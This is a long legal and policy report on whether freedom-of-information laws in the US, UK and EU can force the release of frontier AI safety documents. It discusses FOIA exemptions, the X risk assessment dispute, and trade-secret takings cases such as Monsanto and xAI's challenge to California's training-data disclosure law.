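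Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) argued in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that a later victory would be of little use. Companies share information through GOLD EAGLE under legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. New models were also passing through the review every few weeks. The lawyers noted that the executive order requires agencies to classify only the benchmarking method and does not describe the framework as classified.

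The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that agencies had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its broad requests for lists of actual and potential participants. This gave the agencies much less to search for, while Protect Democracy kept its request for the records that would best explain how the system works.

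### The reply of 30 October

ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October, twelve weeks after the original request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy posted online. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. They withheld every page, saying they could not reasonably separate any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

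| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's Exemption 3 claims rely on the 2015 cybersecurity act. Under Exemption 5, it claims privilege for presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice. It defends its Exemption 4 claims by saying that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. The index does not describe any of the 30 records as containing GOLD EAGLE's terms, although these were one of the four categories.

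These claims are the government's position, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

### How the claims might fare in court

The government's claim to withhold the draft executive order looks the strongest. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and, according to the index, includes discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Both the deliberative privilege and the privilege for legal advice could cover it.

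But the government cites this draft as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either agencies later wrote a final legal opinion that their search missed, or they launched both programmes without a separate document setting out their authority. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to examine whether the search was adequate, even if the draft stays secret.

Exemption 5 is a weaker ground for withholding the framework. An official had announced that the framework was complete, and the exemption's protection for deliberations does not normally cover a finished policy. The government could answer that companies were still reviewing a draft on 4 August, but Exemption 5 protects communications within the government, and officials had shown this document to outside companies.

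The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents too. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge of the same court rejected the privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely among agencies. Hammond told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege at all. That probably goes too far, because an agency can hold a privileged message to or from the president's advisers, but it is hard to see how a text meant for companies would count as one.

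Exemption 1 alone could defeat the request for the framework. The reported remark in August implies that the framework was unclassified then, whereas ONCD claims in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". These positions are not necessarily inconsistent, because Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it if they consider it individually and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. The judge could require a sworn explanation of who classified the framework, when and why. If the framework repeats parts of the classified benchmark, the government would have good reason to remove those passages, but it would still have to explain why it could not release the rest.

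The 2015 act exempts from disclosure "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that someone shares with the federal government under the act. These include descriptions of software vulnerabilities and techniques for blocking attacks. Neither category obviously covers a procedure that officials wrote for reviewing AI models or a list of a company's customers. The government may have a better argument if the withheld pages also describe particular vulnerabilities.

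The names of trusted partners are closer to what Exemption 4 protects. Companies commonly keep their customer lists private, and the government received these lists for a sensitive purpose. Under *Argus Leader*, the judge would still need evidence that the companies actually kept these names secret, and the name of a partner that had announced its early access would be unlikely to be protected. The messages may also contain text that the government wrote, such as conditions of access. Officials could black out the names and release that text, unless another exemption applied.

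If Protect Democracy won completely, the public would learn how federal officials decide who gets a model early, but not what the officials' tests found or whether the model's safety case was sound. Anyone who wanted records about the tests or the safety case would need to make a different request, probably to the federal centre that tests models.

### The federal testing centre stops publishing

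That centre is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It used to publish some of its evaluations, including one from 1 May 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He cited a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June and asked the officials to allow publication as far as possible. His letter is good evidence that the reports had reached Congress, but it does not independently confirm the instruction.

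The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) states that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked centre staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The halt is therefore better established than the reported request, and there is no public official explanation of who ordered the halt or why.

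FOIA still applies to evaluations that the centre does not publish. A requester would have the best chance with tests of openly available models, because the centre can obtain these models without confidential help from the developer. Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone else, so it would not normally protect scores that federal staff produced in such a test. It could cover a score that revealed a developer's confidential information, such as the performance of an unreleased model. Officials could also withhold any classified results under Exemption 1.

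Even a successful requester would be worse off than a reader of the earlier reports, because the requester must know that a test took place and wait for an agency to process the request. The centre's founding director, Jake Taylor, wanted the government to do more than publish its own results. In an essay of 25 August that El-Mallawany cites, he argued that it should establish public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure.

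### Requests to the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Anyone in the world can make a request. The department has 20 working days to reply, but can take reasonable extra time if it needs to weigh the public interest. It can refuse a request that would take staff more than 24 hours to answer, because the cost limit for central government is £600 and staff time is counted at £25 an hour. A request for every record about a model would probably exceed that limit, but a request for one named report might not.

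Suppose someone asks for the complete results of the institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and for any safety documents that OpenAI supplied. The law treats these two kinds of information differently.

Section 41 of the act exempts information that the department obtained from another person if releasing it would give that person grounds to sue for breach of confidence. This exemption could easily cover a safety case OpenAI had supplied in confidence. It would be a poor fit for the institute's own scores, because the institute generated them itself, but the department would still have to consider whether the scores revealed something the company had told it confidentially.

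For the scores, the department would be more likely to rely on section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. It would have to identify a real risk, such as customers leaving because of a weakness that OpenAI's competitors had not had to disclose. The department might add that companies would stop cooperating with the institute if it published their results. This argument is about the institute's ability to do its work, so it would fit better under section 36, which requires a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs.

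Some of the most detailed results could help attackers, and section 24 allows the department to withhold information where this is required to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate confirming that it is required, which is conclusive evidence unless someone successfully appeals against it. The stricter section 23 covers any information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ. If GCHQ staff had contributed to a test, the department could withhold their contribution without showing that its release would cause harm. Section 22A also exempts unfinished research that someone intends to publish, if early release would damage the research or the people involved.

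Sections 22A, 24, 36 and 43 are subject to a public interest test. The department can withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information. In the GPT-5.5 example, the public would have a strong interest in how often the model completed an attack and a much weaker one in the exact commands it used, so the department could release the success rates and remove the commands.

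Section 23 has no such public interest test for recent records. Section 41 formally has none either, but a court would not enforce a duty of confidence if the public interest in disclosure outweighed it, so the department must consider whether a public interest defence would succeed. In doing so, it starts from a presumption in favour of secrecy. US law has no equivalent weighing of interests under Exemption 4. If a federal judge finds that a developer's document is confidential and that its release would harm the developer's business, the judge cannot order disclosure merely because it would help the public understand a serious risk.

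If a department refuses a request, the requester first asks it to review the decision, and can then complain for free to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator (a 2025 act transfers the Commissioner's functions to a new Information Commission). The regulator can examine the withheld material and order its release. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider both the facts and the law. A cabinet minister can sometimes override a disclosure order from the regulator or the tribunal with a certificate under section 53. The Supreme Court made that power much harder to use in *Evans v Attorney General* (2015), holding that the government could not block the release of Prince Charles's letters to ministers simply because it disagreed with a tribunal's decision.

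## Can document requests reach what the EU holds?

The AI Office holds the unredacted Model Reports that developers send it under the EU's code of practice. The office is part of the European Commission, so the EU's access-to-information law, Regulation 1049/2001, applies to these reports. But the EU courts let the Commission refuse access to some classes of documents without examining them. The Commission withheld a similar report by the social media company X on that basis, and continued to do so even after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found the refusal unjustified.

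### How an EU request works

EU citizens, people who live in a member state and organisations registered in one can request documents. The applicant must describe the documents precisely enough for staff to find them but need not give a reason. Under the European Commission's (2024) detailed rules for applying the regulation, the department concerned has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 if the request is complex or large.

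If the department refuses all or part of the request, the applicant has 15 working days to make a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission's Secretariat-General to review the refusal. The Secretariat-General has 15 working days to reply and can extend this once. If it misses the deadline, the law treats its silence as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. The Commission takes much longer on average than the regulation allows, according to *Inconsistent and Imprecise Explanations*, an academic commentary on a case brought by the New York Times.

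The Commission can refuse a request only on grounds listed in Article 4 of the regulation. Two are especially relevant to safety documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical, and the Commission must still release the document if an overriding public interest requires it. The public security exception has no such balancing test, so the Commission could use it to withhold a method of evading a model's safeguards, however strong the public interest in knowing it.

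Applicants must prove the overriding public interest themselves, and the courts expect specific arguments. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner ByteDance, asked the Commission for internal documents about its decision to place the company under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital firms. The Commission refused while ByteDance was challenging that decision in court, and the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026) upheld the refusal because of that pending lawsuit. The court accepted that transparency is a public interest but found Batchelor's arguments too general. It added that transparency carries less weight for documents from an administrative procedure than for those from lawmaking.

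If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. When a company wrote the document, the Commission normally consults the company, gives it at least five working days to respond, and decides for itself if no answer comes. If the Commission plans to release text over the company's objection, it must wait ten working days, during which the company can ask the General Court to block the release. Whatever the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone, so a researcher cannot use the regulation to obtain a copy by promising to keep it secret.

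After a final refusal, the applicant can complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free and possible for up to two years. She can inspect the withheld document, but her findings do not bind the Commission. If the court annuls the refusal, the Commission must make a new decision, which may be another refusal on better grounds. The applicant has about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline.

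According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026), people made 6,434 initial and 697 confirmatory applications in 2025. The General Court gave six judgments on the Commission's handling of requests, annulling its decision completely in two cases and partly in three. The few applicants who get a judgment therefore have a reasonable chance of at least partly winning. The Ombudsman closed 104 cases involving access to Commission documents and found maladministration in eight.

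### The general presumption of confidentiality

The Commission must normally examine each document and consider what it could release. The courts have created an exception called the general presumption of confidentiality. It lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one, on the assumption that the same reasons for secrecy apply to all of them. Where the presumption applies, the institution does not have to consider partial release either.

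The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010) for files from State aid reviews, in which the Commission examines government subsidies. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists later cases on merger reviews, on the early stages of action against member states that break EU law, and on ongoing anti-fraud investigations. In each of these areas, specialised rules give outsiders no right to see the file and require the Commission to keep it confidential. The courts reasoned that these rules would lose their purpose if anyone could obtain the file through an access request.

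An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case T-225/24 / Judgment* (2025) summarises a State aid case in which the court described the presumption as "not irrebuttable", but the applicant still lost. Either ground is hard to prove for an applicant who has not read the document.

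EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, describes the Court as very understanding of the Commission's wish for secrecy, but notes that the Court rejected the Commission's position on impact assessments. The Commission went further in its detailed rules of December 2024, which presume that harm would result from releasing documents in procedures under the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and "comparable administrative procedures". The rules do not limit this presumption to ongoing procedures, so the Commission could rely on it even after a case has closed. They mention an overriding public interest as a way to defeat the presumption, but omit the other way that the Court recognised in 2010.

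Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that the Commission cited no court authority for extending the presumption to the two digital laws. The Commission argued in Batchelor's case that its procedure resembled a competition investigation, but the court did not need to decide that point. Two direct challenges to the 2024 rules were pending in November 2025. The Commission's internal rules cannot override the regulation, so a court could still reject the presumption for these procedures.

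### The X risk assessment case

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess each year the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. A platform sends its report to the Commission and must publish it, with permitted redactions, within three months of receiving an independent audit.

The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist requested it on 26 September. The Commission refused the request in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the journalist made a confirmatory application the next day. In December the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, partly because it considered that the company had failed to assess some risks diligently. It confirmed the refusal on 20 June 2024, more than seven months after the confirmatory application, adding that the report was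 now part of an investigation file and was covered by a general presumption against disclosure.

The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the report, and on 15 November the Ombudsman gave her preliminary view that the presumption was unreasonable. X published a redacted version on 27 November, the last day the law allowed. The journalist replied that "key parts" were missing, so the dispute continued over whether the Commission should examine what X had removed.

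The Commission mainly argued that a DSA investigation works like a competition investigation. It reasoned that X was entitled to expect confidentiality because the DSA gives only the parties a right to see the file and imposes professional secrecy on officials. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, answered that the DSA differs from competition law because it requires platforms to publish these reports whether or not an investigation is open. In her view, a document written for eventual publication is unlikely to be entirely commercially sensitive, and X could not expect all of it to stay secret.

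In its reply to Anjinho's recommendation, the European Commission maintained that X's duty to publish its own version of the report did not give the public a right to see the Commission's file. It said that releasing the report first would bypass X's right to decide what to redact, and that if X did not respond to a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages were dangerous to disclose. Anjinho pointed out that, on this reasoning, the Commission could never release any document by an outside author. The Commission's own 2024 rules support her, because under them staff must decide based on the information they have when an author does not reply.

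The two sides also disagreed about how disclosure would affect cooperation. The Commission feared that platforms and informants would become reluctant to share information. Anjinho replied that platforms are legally obliged to supply it and risk fines if they don't. This answers the concern well for compulsory reports, but less well for informants and for anything platforms volunteer in discussions with officials.

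The Commission's least convincing argument was that wanting to understand a platform's risks, or to check whether it obeys the law, is a private interest, and that many private interests do not add up to a public one. Anjinho disagreed because large platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which harm society as well as individual victims. She added that fast-developing AI tools increase the public interest in timely information about such risks. A court could agree with her and still refuse access, as one did when it found Batchelor's case for transparency too general.

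Anjinho also warned that platforms will report on similar subjects every year, while investigations can last much longer than a year. A presumption tied to an open investigation could therefore keep the Commission from examining successive reports, even on subjects it was not investigating.

On 3 November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had redacted, and explain any part it still withheld. The Commission rejected the recommendation. It referred the journalist to X's published version and said it had not contested X's redactions. The Commission had earlier told the Ombudsman that it generally assesses platforms' redactions and the reasons for them. But it did not share its assessment of X's redactions, so nobody outside could review it.

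The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May and upheld the finding of maladministration. More than two and a half years after the request, the Commission had given the journalist only a reference to what X had published. The Ombudsman found that the Commission should have looked at the redacted passages, but did not decide that any of them should become public. No court had ruled on the refusal, and the time limit for challenging it had almost certainly passed. The journalist could submit a new request if the relevant facts had changed, and sue if the Commission refused again.

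### Documents about an AI border-control project

The EU courts have considered access to documents about an AI system in a case where the public body did examine them. The system came from iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested technology meant to detect from travellers' faces whether they were lying. In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for documents about the project's approval and documents the participants had produced. The agency released some material and withheld the rest to protect the participants' commercial interests.

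The General Court annulled part of this refusal in 2021 because the agency had not dealt with the request for documents about the project's approval and had withheld some text that fell outside the commercial exception. Breyer lost on the remaining documents. The court accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and should be publicly funded, but held that the published research results would be enough for that debate. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (2023).

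Breyer partly succeeded because the agency had to justify its refusal document by document. If the agency could have relied on a general presumption, the court would have had no reason to examine which passages were commercially sensitive.

The ruling on the public interest is less helpful to people who want AI safety documents. The Commission could argue that a published system card, like the results of iBorderCtrl, gives the public enough for an informed debate. But iBorderCtrl was an experiment, whereas a released model is already in use, and a system card is only the developer's own summary.

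### What would happen to a request for a Model Report?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as investigations, audits, and public and national security. Article 55 expressly applies this rule to documents obtained from developers of models with systemic risk.

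Article 78 requires the Commission to protect a list of interests "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. It does not expressly require the Commission to keep every such document secret, so a requester could argue that the Commission must look for the sensitive passages and release the rest. The Commission would probably answer that Article 78 is the AI Act's equivalent of the professional secrecy rule it relied on in the X case.

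Like X's risk assessment, a Model Report is a company's account of its own product's dangers and safeguards, sent to a regulator that can fine the company. Platforms report every year, while the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers update a Model Report as risks change. Either document may contain trade secrets or security weaknesses alongside explanation that would harm nobody if released.

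Platforms must by law publish their risk assessments, with redactions, but the AI Act has no such rule for Model Reports. The code of practice requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A requester therefore cannot rely on the Ombudsman's strongest argument, because a developer can say that it never wrote the full report for the public. Her other points still apply. A long report is unlikely to be sensitive throughout, and the Commission can consult the developer about any passage that might be.

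Someone requesting a Model Report has one advantage over the journalist in the X case, because developers submit these reports routinely and most will not be part of an investigation file at the time of the request. The 2024 rules do not name the AI Act, so the Commission would have to argue that receiving a routine report counts as a "comparable administrative procedure", and a court might not accept that.

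The Commission could also refuse a routine report without claiming that it is part of an investigation. In *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment*, Fanta (2024) asked for two reports that Wikipedia's non-profit operator had submitted. The Commission withheld both on commercial grounds although, as he pointed out, Wikipedia sells no advertising and charges its users nothing. He made a confirmatory application, and the request's public page still lists it as awaiting review.

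A Model Report could become harder for the public to obtain if the Commission suspected the developer of breaking the law and began proceedings that can lead to a fine. Such proceedings have had their own rules since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The developer can see the file once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, but the rules give the public no such right. Documents from the file may be used only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. These rules closely resemble the competition procedures for which the courts have accepted a presumption against disclosure.

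The same rules do let the Commission prepare a public version. It can require the developer to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe the redactions. It can also disclose information the developer calls confidential if an overriding interest favours disclosure, after giving the developer a week to object. These powers make it harder to argue that the harmless parts of such a report cannot be separated from the rest.

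If the AI Office individually examined the report on the invented biological planning test described earlier, it could remove the details of the task and of the method for evading safeguards, then release the sample sizes, the ratio of 1.8 and the fact that nobody had repeated the safeguard test. The developer might object that releasing a result so close to the threshold would damage its business, and the office would then have to weigh that harm against the public interest. In that weighing, EU law gives special treatment to information about emissions into the environment, but not to AI test results. Under a general presumption against disclosure, the office could refuse the request without examining the report.

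No request for a Model Report, or Commission decision on one, appears to be public so far. Applicants do not have to publish their requests, so someone may have asked privately. People do use the regulation to ask the AI Office for other records. In one request on AsktheEU, a website for sending and publishing such requests, the applicant asked for the names of the academics and other experts who helped draft the code of practice.

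The first person refused a Model Report will have to choose between complaining to the Ombudsman and going to court. A complaint would be free, but the X case took about 20 months, and the Commission ignored the Ombudsman's finding. A lawsuit would require a lawyer and might mean paying the Commission's costs, but only a judgment could force the Commission to reconsider.

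## When does commercial secrecy give way to safety information?

A request for a frontier AI safety document can fail in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU because the developer says the text is commercially secret. Lawmakers overrode this objection decades ago for safety tests on pesticides and toxic chemicals, but they have not yet done so for tests on frontier AI models. The US Constitution allows them to do so if they change the rules before companies have good reason to rely on secrecy, or if they pay companies for the information disclosed.

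### Which parts of a safety document could be trade secrets?

US, EU and UK law all define a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that this can cover research ideas, training data, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and staff diversity figures.

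*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that specific instructions are easier to protect than general descriptions because a competitor can copy them directly. A safety document contains both. The table applies the definition to the document's main parts and shows separately whether publishing them would be dangerous.

| Part of the document | Could it be a trade secret? | Could it help an attacker? |
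|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes, if the method is new and competitors could copy it | Yes, if the tasks come from weapons or hacking work, but sample sizes and scoring rules rarely would |
| Test results | Seldom for a released model, more plausibly for an unreleased one | Sometimes, if a score shows which safeguard is weakest |
| Capability thresholds | Hardly, once the developer has published them in its framework | Rarely |
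| Safeguards | Yes for the design of a filter, less plausibly for how often it fails | Yes for a way around a filter, especially an unfixed one |
| Model architecture and training methods | Yes, this is the strongest claim | Mainly by helping someone build a similar model without safeguards |

Readers most need the test results, and a developer's claim to keep them secret is often weak. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves, so hiding most of its scores protects little. The claim is stronger for results from a version with the safeguards switched off, because outsiders can't normally obtain one. A bad score might also drive customers away, but a US court could refuse to call it a trade secret because that harm comes from what customers learn about the product, not from anything a competitor could copy. A European or British authority might still withhold the score, because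 the exceptions to disclosure there protect commercial interests more generally.

Test methods are harder to classify. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient test, which a competitor could reconstruct from the basic idea alone. The developer could then redact the entire description of the test under the state bills Hattingh examined. Readers would see the result but couldn't judge whether the test measured anything useful.

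Commercial secrecy protects one company's income, while security secrecy protects people an attacker might harm. The public interest can therefore sometimes justify publishing a profitable method, but it makes little sense as a reason to publish a dangerous one. The security reason for hiding a way around a safeguard also mostly disappears once every developer with the same weakness has fixed it, whereas a training method can stay commercially valuable for as long as competitors have nothing better.

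A developer can often justify the same redaction on both trade secret and public safety grounds. SB 53 lists these grounds separately, so limiting only the trade secret ground would not release a passage that the developer could also withhold for public safety.

### When does forced disclosure take a company's property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on its pesticides to register them for sale. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of that research, and Monsanto sued.

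The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

- Between 1972 and 1978, federal law let companies mark data as trade secrets and forbade the agency to publish them. Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, so publishing this data could be a taking.
- After the 1978 law took effect, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish the data and chose to register its products anyway. Publishing this data would not be a taking.
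- Before 1972, the law had given no such guarantee, and the government had long regulated pesticides. Monsanto had no protected expectation for this data either.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court left the pesticide data disclosure law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of the law. The Constitution therefore does not forbid a government to publish a trade secret, but it may require the government to pay the owner. For a valuable AI training method, the compensation could be large enough to deter a legislature from requiring disclosure.

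A company can reasonably expect secrecy even if nobody promised it. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled for the companies. They could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes to themselves.

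Massachusetts argued that disclosure was a condition of selling tobacco there, just as Monsanto had accepted disclosure in return for registration. Judge Torruella's lead opinion rejected the comparison because permission to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit. The Supreme Court took a similar view of the right to sell raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A state would therefore have a stronger legal position if it offered AI developers something valuable in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits.

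The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, has been more favourable to disclosure. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report the costs and profits behind large price rises. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about whether part of the law violated the right to free speech, but all three judges on the panel rejected the takings claim.

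In that case the court applied the test for whether regulation amounts to a taking when it reduces the value of property without seizing it. Judges consider the economic damage to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The manufacturers challenged the whole public-interest exception before Oregon had ever used it, so they had to show that every possible use would be a taking, and they could not. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on the case, concludes that the claim failed because of this choice of challenge. A company contesting the release of one secret would have a better chance.

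FindLaw explains that the Oregon ruling also relied on drug companies being in a highly regulated industry, where they should expect some disclosure. Judge Bea gave another reason that would be easier to apply to AI. Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company there could reasonably expect absolute secrecy. A state that writes such an exception into its AI laws early could make the same argument later.

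The drug manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, one of their questions is whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026), which had its own disclosure case before the Ninth Circuit, filed a brief arguing that the court's reasoning undermined rights that companies in other industries depend on.

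### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes personal information and how the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets, so it tests more directly how far a state can force disclosure.

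Training data can matter for safety as well as copyright. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check whether a developer has done this if they know nothing about the data, and a high-level summary might not include that information.

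xAI sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025 and published a short summary the next day, saying that it revealed no trade secrets. The company then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Judge Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI was entitled to sue because it had only partly complied and the state had not promised to leave it alone. But he found none of its three constitutional claims likely to succeed.

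In its takings claim, xAI argued that California was appropriating its secrets outright and that the law unfairly destroyed much of their value. The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry instead of its own secrets. He criticized its "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). For example, xAI alleged that differences between companies' datasets matter, but not that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

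A company could overcome this obstacle with better evidence. xAI could describe a particular method in a confidential court filing and explain how a published summary would reveal it. Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal much. He argues that if xAI had invented a new way to filter data, it could admit that it filters data without disclosing how.

xAI's free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The company argued that California was forcing it to speak and asked the judge to apply the strictest constitutional test. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI product to use. PPC Land reports that he applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but to get a preliminary injunction,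 a company must show that it is likely to win.

xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He did not finally decide the issue, because there was still little evidence about how the law would apply to xAI.

xAI appealed in March. At the hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. Even a loss for xAI on appeal would decide only whether California can enforce the law for now.

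SB 53 lets developers redact their trade secrets, which makes it safer from a takings claim but does not protect it from a free speech claim. The Ninth Circuit's climate disclosure decision gives developers an argument for a free speech claim. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that on 9 November the court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, but blocked a requirement to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. A model's test scores are similar to emissions figures because they are facts about the developer's own product. A safety framework looks more like the blocked risk reports because it deals with future dangers. California could answer that a framework describes the safety of a product that people are about to use.

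### US laws on chemicals and pesticides

The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged is still the clearest example of a legislature putting safety data ahead of commercial secrecy. It makes public the objectives, methods, results and significance of tests on a registered pesticide, even where the company calls them trade secrets. The company can normally keep secret its manufacturing process and certain details of ingredients that do not kill the pest, but the EPA may disclose even those if necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

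Congress also tried to limit the benefit to competitors by requiring anyone who wants to inspect the data to declare that they are not seeking it for a multinational pesticide producer. The public can therefore read a study without the agency giving a rival the research it would need to register a copy of the pesticide in another country.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, bars the EPA from treating health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, including the underlying data, as confidential. The EPA can remove information that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of chemicals in a mixture. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most other secrecy claims when they make them, and many claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

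If the pesticide rule applied to the hypothetical biological planning test described earlier, readers would get the figures that the developer left out of its system card. But they might also get the full task and the method for evading the safeguards, because both are part of the test methods. A legislature could borrow the rule's treatment of commercial secrets, but would need to add an exception for information that helps attackers.

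Another US law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, gives the public a way to contest secrecy. Under the Act, companies report hazardous chemicals at their sites to state and local authorities. A company can withhold the exact identity of a chemical as a trade secret, but it must give the EPA the unredacted report and its reasons, including why disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and why rivals could not identify the chemical by analysing the product.

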